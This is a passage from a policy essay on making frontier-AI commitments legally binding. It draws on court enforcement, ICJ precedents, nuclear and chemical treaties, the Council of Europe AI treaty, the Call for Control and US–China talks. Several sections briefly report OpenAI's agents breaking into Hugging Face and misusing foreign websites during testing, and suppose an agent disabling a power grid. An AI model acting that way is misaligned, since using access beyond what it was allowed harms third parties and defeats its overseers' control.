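Only a few current promises are precise enough to support a deception case, mostly promises to publish a document, run a named test or keep a particular safeguard. Judges can interpret vaguer promises, but they are more likely to dismiss them than to turn them into strict duties.

Investigators can demand internal emails and test records that people compiling scorecards and peer reviewers would not see. But investigations usually start only after something has gone wrong, and companies can be slow to help. Stanciuc reports that, according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI answered his September subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

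A developer with American customers can't escape American courts, and an injunction or a second FTC violation could be very expensive. But the developer can avoid future liability by changing its promise before it changes its conduct. American courts and regulators also have little power over a foreign developer that gives its models away and has no assets in the United States.

More people are willing to enforce company promises than commitments under any international scheme. Florida's Republican attorney general and California's Democratic one are both suing OpenAI, and private groups can sue when officials won't. Of these enforcers, only the Federal Trade Commission has nationwide authority over the promises, and it could lose interest in them as quickly as it gained it.

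## From declaration to treaty or customary law

American courts can enforce OpenAI's promises, but they cannot make France or China keep a promise that its leaders made at a summit. To be enforceable, that promise has to become international law. Governments normally make a promise binding by negotiating a treaty, which can take decades. Occasionally a public statement binds the government that made it, and a practice that nearly every government follows can become customary law.

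### Can a declaration bind by itself?

In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. The next year the French president and several ministers said publicly that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be the last. In December 1974 the court ruled that these statements legally bound France and closed the case because nothing was left to decide.

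The judges decided whether France had intended to bind itself by looking at what its officials had said and in what circumstances. No other government had to accept the promise or give anything in return. But the judges said that courts should interpret a statement narrowly if it limits a state's freedom. New Zealand tried to reopen the case in 1995, when France was preparing to resume underground testing, but failed because France had promised to end only atmospheric tests.

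The court has since been reluctant to find such promises. In 1975 Mali's president told a journalist that he would accept an African commission's ruling on a disputed border even if it put the line through his own capital. The court held in 1986 that he had not bound Mali, because two neighbours who wanted a binding deal could have signed one.

Bolivia, which lost its coastline to Chile in a nineteenth-century war, asked the International Court of Justice to rule that Chile had to negotiate over giving it access to the sea. It relied on decades of Chilean letters, statements and joint declarations. In 2018 the court ruled against Bolivia by 12 votes to 3. It treated a 1975 declaration, in which the two countries' presidents agreed to continue their dialogue, as a political document. It also held that the statements could not create a duty together when none of them did so alone.

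Governments can bind themselves by accident. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Bahrain and Qatar were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister insisted he had never meant to make one. This is one reason drafters often write "not legally binding" into a declaration.

The promise in the Paris Declaration to "ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" is public, and a president or prime minister can bind a state, but almost everything else counts against treating the promise as legally binding. Governments signed alongside companies, which can't make treaties, and left each country to decide what "rigorous" means. They could have negotiated a treaty if they had wanted one. Citing the Bletchley and Paris declarations together wouldn't help, because the International Court of Justice held in Bolivia v. Chile (2018)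 that grounds which create no obligation individually can't create one together.

A leader could also bind a country by making a promise alone. Suppose the American president announced, as a formal legal commitment, that no company in the United States would train a model above a stated size until a public institute had tested its previous one. This would bind the United States internationally without a Senate vote, as France's 1974 promise to stop atmospheric nuclear tests bound France. Other governments would have trouble bringing a breach before the International Court of Justice, though. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never accepted it.

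### Custom

A practice becomes customary international law when governments generally follow it and do so because they believe that international law requires it. For example, governments roll out a red carpet for a visiting president as a courtesy, but they refrain from arresting him because they believe the law forbids it, so only the second practice is customary law.

The sentence from Paris has not become customary law, because states neither generally follow it nor treat it as legally binding. Few governments have any safety standards for frontier developers, and companies' own testing doesn't count as state practice, because only states and sometimes international organisations can create custom. The governments that do regulate have acted for domestic reasons. California's legislators, for example, cited no international duty when they passed SB 53.

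In 1969 the International Court of Justice accepted that custom can form quickly if practice is extensive and nearly uniform. But it said the practice must include the states whose interests the rule particularly affects, which for frontier AI means the United States and China. A government that consistently objects while a rule is forming is exempt from it.

An older customary rule, that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights, may be more useful. The International Court of Justice applied it in 1949, after two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in 1946 and 44 sailors died. The court ruled that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. By analogy, a government that learns that a developer's AI agents are breaking into foreign computers might have to stop them, or at least warn the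 victims. Declarations would then matter as evidence, because a government that acknowledged at Bletchley that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm can't easily claim it was unaware of the risk.

States disagree about how far this duty applies online, and in 2015 a UN expert group listed it only among voluntary norms. Winning in court might not bring quick relief either. Albania, for example, did not pay Britain until 1996.

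### Five months after Chernobyl

In January 1985 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on which nuclear accidents governments should report to their neighbours and what the reports should include. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told nobody abroad. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout, and that evening Moscow admitted there had been an accident.

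Government experts met in Vienna in July and agreed on a draft in about four weeks. IAEA members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September, together with a convention on emergency assistance.

The notification convention turned the advice into a duty. The country where the accident happens must immediately tell the IAEA and any country that might be affected what happened, when and where. It must then supply further facts, such as the likely cause and the amount of radioactive material released, and answer questions. Every party must name a contact point that is always available.

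The duty to report an accident applies only if radioactive material might cross a border in amounts that matter for safety, and the government that would have to report makes the first judgement on whether it might. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report those too. The convention has no penalties, and a party can opt out of having disputes go to court.

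These gaps mattered in 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that there had been an accident. Because the levels in Europe were harmless, Russia may not have had a duty to report anything, and no one could make it explain what had happened.

### Chemicals and the slow route

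Rich countries that banned a pesticide at home often kept exporting it to countries without the staff to judge the danger. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted a voluntary code on pesticides in 1985, and the UN Environment Programme published guidelines on trade in chemicals in 1987. In 1989 both organisations added a procedure called prior informed consent.

Officials circulated a summary of the evidence on each listed chemical, and every government then stated whether it would accept imports of that chemical. Exporting governments were supposed to respect those decisions. About 150 countries eventually took part. Negotiators began writing a treaty in 1996 and finished in two years. They were describing a system that many of their own officials already ran.

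The Rotterdam Convention, adopted in 1998, requires exporting governments to make their companies obey the importing country's decision. It also sets a test for adding a chemical to its list. The process begins when governments in two regions report that they have banned or severely restricted the chemical. A government that refuses imports of a chemical must also stop domestic production for its own market, so it can't use the treaty to protect local manufacturers.

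| | Nuclear accidents | Hazardous chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary rules | 1985 | 1985 and 1987; consent procedure added in 1989 |
| Treaty adopted | September 1986 | September 1998 |
| Treaty in force | October 1986 | February 2004 |
| Main addition | Duty to report an accident immediately | Duty to enforce the importer's decision on the exporter |
| Main gap | No penalty, and no duty to prevent accidents | No compliance committee until 2019 |

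The treaty made the chemicals system slower in one respect, because adding a chemical to the list requires consensus. Since 2006, a few governments, including Russia and Kazakhstan, have blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos, which causes cancer. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

AI has nothing like the consent procedure that officials ran for nearly a decade before the treaty. The Hiroshima reports are regular, but no government has to decide anything after reading one. A closer equivalent would be for any government that restricts a model on safety grounds to notify the others, so that each could decide whether to allow it. Governments could start this voluntarily and find out whether the notices were useful before making them compulsory.

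### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

Governments began discussing weapons that choose and attack targets without human control in 2014, under a 1980s treaty on conventional weapons. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to develop rules within two years but left open whether those rules will be legally binding (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but Russia, the United States and Israel were among those opposed.

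The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but in the final text the parties promised only to "elaborate" a possible accord.

Farge reports that some observers now want to leave the forum, as governments did when the same talks produced only weak rules on landmines. Canada then invited willing countries to write their own treaty, which they finished in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Many countries destroyed their stockpiles anyway, but Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the treaty after Russia's invasion of Ukraine made them feel less safe. Landmines had users and producers all over the world, whereas a frontier AI treaty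 made in the same way would start without the countries where most of the developers are.

### The treaty that already exists

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States have signed it. The treaty requires governments to assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. It takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and had not reached that number by the end of 2025.

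The exemptions remove much of what matters for frontier AI.

- National defence is entirely outside the treaty, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security.
- Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- The full duties apply to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, a government may choose "other appropriate measures".

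The treaty's research exemption might have applied when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, because the break-in happened during testing, though a lawyer could argue that hacking a company interferes with someone's rights. Parties to the treaty report on their conduct to a conference of the other parties, and no court enforces it. The treaty is legally binding, but it requires less of a frontier developer than the EU's voluntary code does.

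### The Call for Control and a new body in Shanghai

After that summer's break-ins, leaders from 21 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

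The Call combines jobs that other fields usually give to separate bodies. The Basel Committee sets banking standards but doesn't inspect banks, while the IAEA inspects nuclear facilities. Convening governments when a developer crosses a capability threshold would be new, and it would depend on someone noticing the crossing. The Call doesn't explain how the institution would get access to models. Its request that companies adopt "mandatory" testing is odd, since only governments can make testing mandatory. Leaders who sign the Call also promise very little, because it is a request to explore an idea.

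Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. She adds that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement when Britain chairs the G20. All six countries are G20 members, so the G20 might be a better place to start than the UN.

China has its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it and base it there (China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026)). Its aims include safe and equitable AI and a narrower gap between rich and poor countries. China Daily mentions no duty on developers to test models or report incidents. The signed agreement gives the organisation a firmer legal basis than a call to explore creating one, and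 the organisation could adopt safety standards later. If the signatories of the Call build a separate institution, each developer's government could choose the one with weaker requirements.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they added a communication channel for AI incidents and scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official statements side by side. They are nearly identical, but the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where China writes "AI".

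Neither statement defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) also reports a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. Such a channel is only useful if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

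The November meeting in Shenzhen produced less written agreement. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that a human should be involved before any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

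China's official account contains neither point. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The longer Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), reports that Trump listed super intelligence alongside farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments published a statement by Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the new military understanding would work.

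An interview remark about undefined guardrails would create no legal duty under the court's test. It may not lead to one soon either, since at the same summit Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation and rejected global rules (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

The incident channel has better prospects because it requires little of either side. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. An equivalent agreement for AI would require both governments to report a short list of events through the channel within a fixed number of hours. The list would include, for example, the theft of a frontier model's weights or an agent breaking into the other country's critical infrastructure.

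### Two designs for an AI treaty

In a framework convention, governments first agree on general aims and institutions, and add specific duties in later protocols. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed one for AI in 2024. The best precedent is the protection of the ozone layer. A convention of March 1985 required no country to cut its use of any chemical, but the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 set deadlines for cuts.

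The protocol also solved two problems that AI negotiators will face, getting countries to join and updating the rules afterwards. It restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, which gives them a reason to join. A two-thirds majority can speed up cuts in chemicals the protocol already covers, and the faster cuts bind every party without new ratifications. An AI protocol could let a majority revise a computing threshold or a required test in the same way.

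Ozone was an easier problem, because only a few companies made most of the chemicals and they were developing substitutes. The 1992 framework convention on climate change followed the same plan, but global emissions are much higher today. A framework for AI could likewise lead to years of meetings with little effect.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten's conditional AI safety treaty would impose demanding duties from the start. Developers training a model above a computing threshold would have to accept audits of the model, their information security and their governance. A network of public AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. A developer that passed its audits could continue, so governments wouldn't have to agree beforehand that frontier AI is too dangerous to build. They would still need to agree on what risk is unacceptable,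 which no company or government has yet stated clearly.

Such a treaty could also answer the companies' complaint that it is pointless to stop unless others do, by taking effect only when both the United States and China ratify it. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has a similar clause, which names 44 countries that must ratify. The United States and China are among those that haven't, so the treaty is still not in force, but it has had some influence. Its organisation runs a global network of monitoring stations, and only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear bomb this century.

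### The case for staying with soft law

The United States normally needs a two-thirds Senate vote to join a treaty. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but a successor can drop them just as easily. A declaration needs no Senate vote, and governments can revise it every year as models change.

Making a text binding gives governments a reason to weaken it. During the Council of Europe negotiations, officials reportedly accepted softer rules for private companies partly to keep the United States involved.

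Testing methods and capability thresholds are poorly suited to a treaty's main text because they will soon be out of date. This objection is much weaker for incident reporting. The rules on who must notify whom, and how fast, in the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident have changed little since it was adopted. Each government would also like the others to be legally bound to report incidents.

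### Would an accident speed things up?

Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments had agreed on a duty to report nuclear accidents, but they took eight years to agree on a convention on reactor safety. The convention, adopted in 1994, relies on peer review and has no penalties. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Switzerland proposed amending it to require upgrades to older reactors. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and in 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

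An AI accident would probably follow this pattern and lead to reporting duties first, because reporting is cheap and frightened neighbours want information before anything else. Duties to test, pause or redesign models would cost companies much more, and governments with leading developers would resist them even after serious harm. The events of summer 2026 are weak evidence for this, since Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel about two months after the Hugging Face break-in. But the Paris signatories could not even agree that they needed a common place to report incidents.

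The 1986 negotiations also moved quickly because negotiators could start from guidelines written the year before. AI negotiators could start from the incident rules in the EU's code and the American state laws, but those rules are written for companies reporting to their own regulator and would have to be adapted for an international agreement.

Under an AI notification treaty, the American government would have had to tell Australia and Austria that OpenAI's agents had misused websites there. It could have done so only if OpenAI had told it first, which no federal law requires. For such a treaty to work, each party would therefore have to require its AI companies to report incidents to the government.

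A severe accident could also make governments less open. If an AI agent disabled a foreign power grid, the affected country might suspect a deliberate attack, and the developer's government might stay silent for fear of retaliation or claims for damages. The Soviet Union could not hide the Chernobyl accident once the fallout reached Sweden, but an AI company and its government might hope that nobody would trace the intrusion. Governments therefore have good reason to agree on reporting rules before such an accident happens.

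### The four questions for frontier AI

Most of the existing texts don't state duties precisely enough to show when one has been broken. The US–China channel has no definition of an incident, the guardrails have no content, and the Council of Europe treaty lets governments choose their own measures for companies. Governments could already write a precise reporting duty, with listed events and a deadline in hours, or a precise computing threshold, but they can't yet write a precise limit on risk.

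Making a commitment legally binding doesn't make breaches easier to detect. Satellites can photograph a large data centre but can't show what its owner is training there, and the victim of an AI intrusion may never learn who was responsible. A treaty would need inspection rights like those of the IAEA. Among the candidate AI commitments, only the Call for Control proposes an international body to enable verification, and its signatories have agreed only to have UN members explore it.

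A treaty would let an injured government claim reparation and retaliate lawfully if it got none. Few governments could retaliate against the United States or China without hurting themselves more. Trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol would add pressure if most large economies joined the treaty, but a powerful country can refuse to join, or leave when its government changes.

The governments that most want binding rules generally don't have the leverage to enforce them, as the autonomous weapons talks showed. The United States and China could each penalize the other heavily, and each has reason to fear the other's AI accidents. So far they have agreed only to hold talks and answer each other's calls. Trump has said he opposes anything like global regulation.
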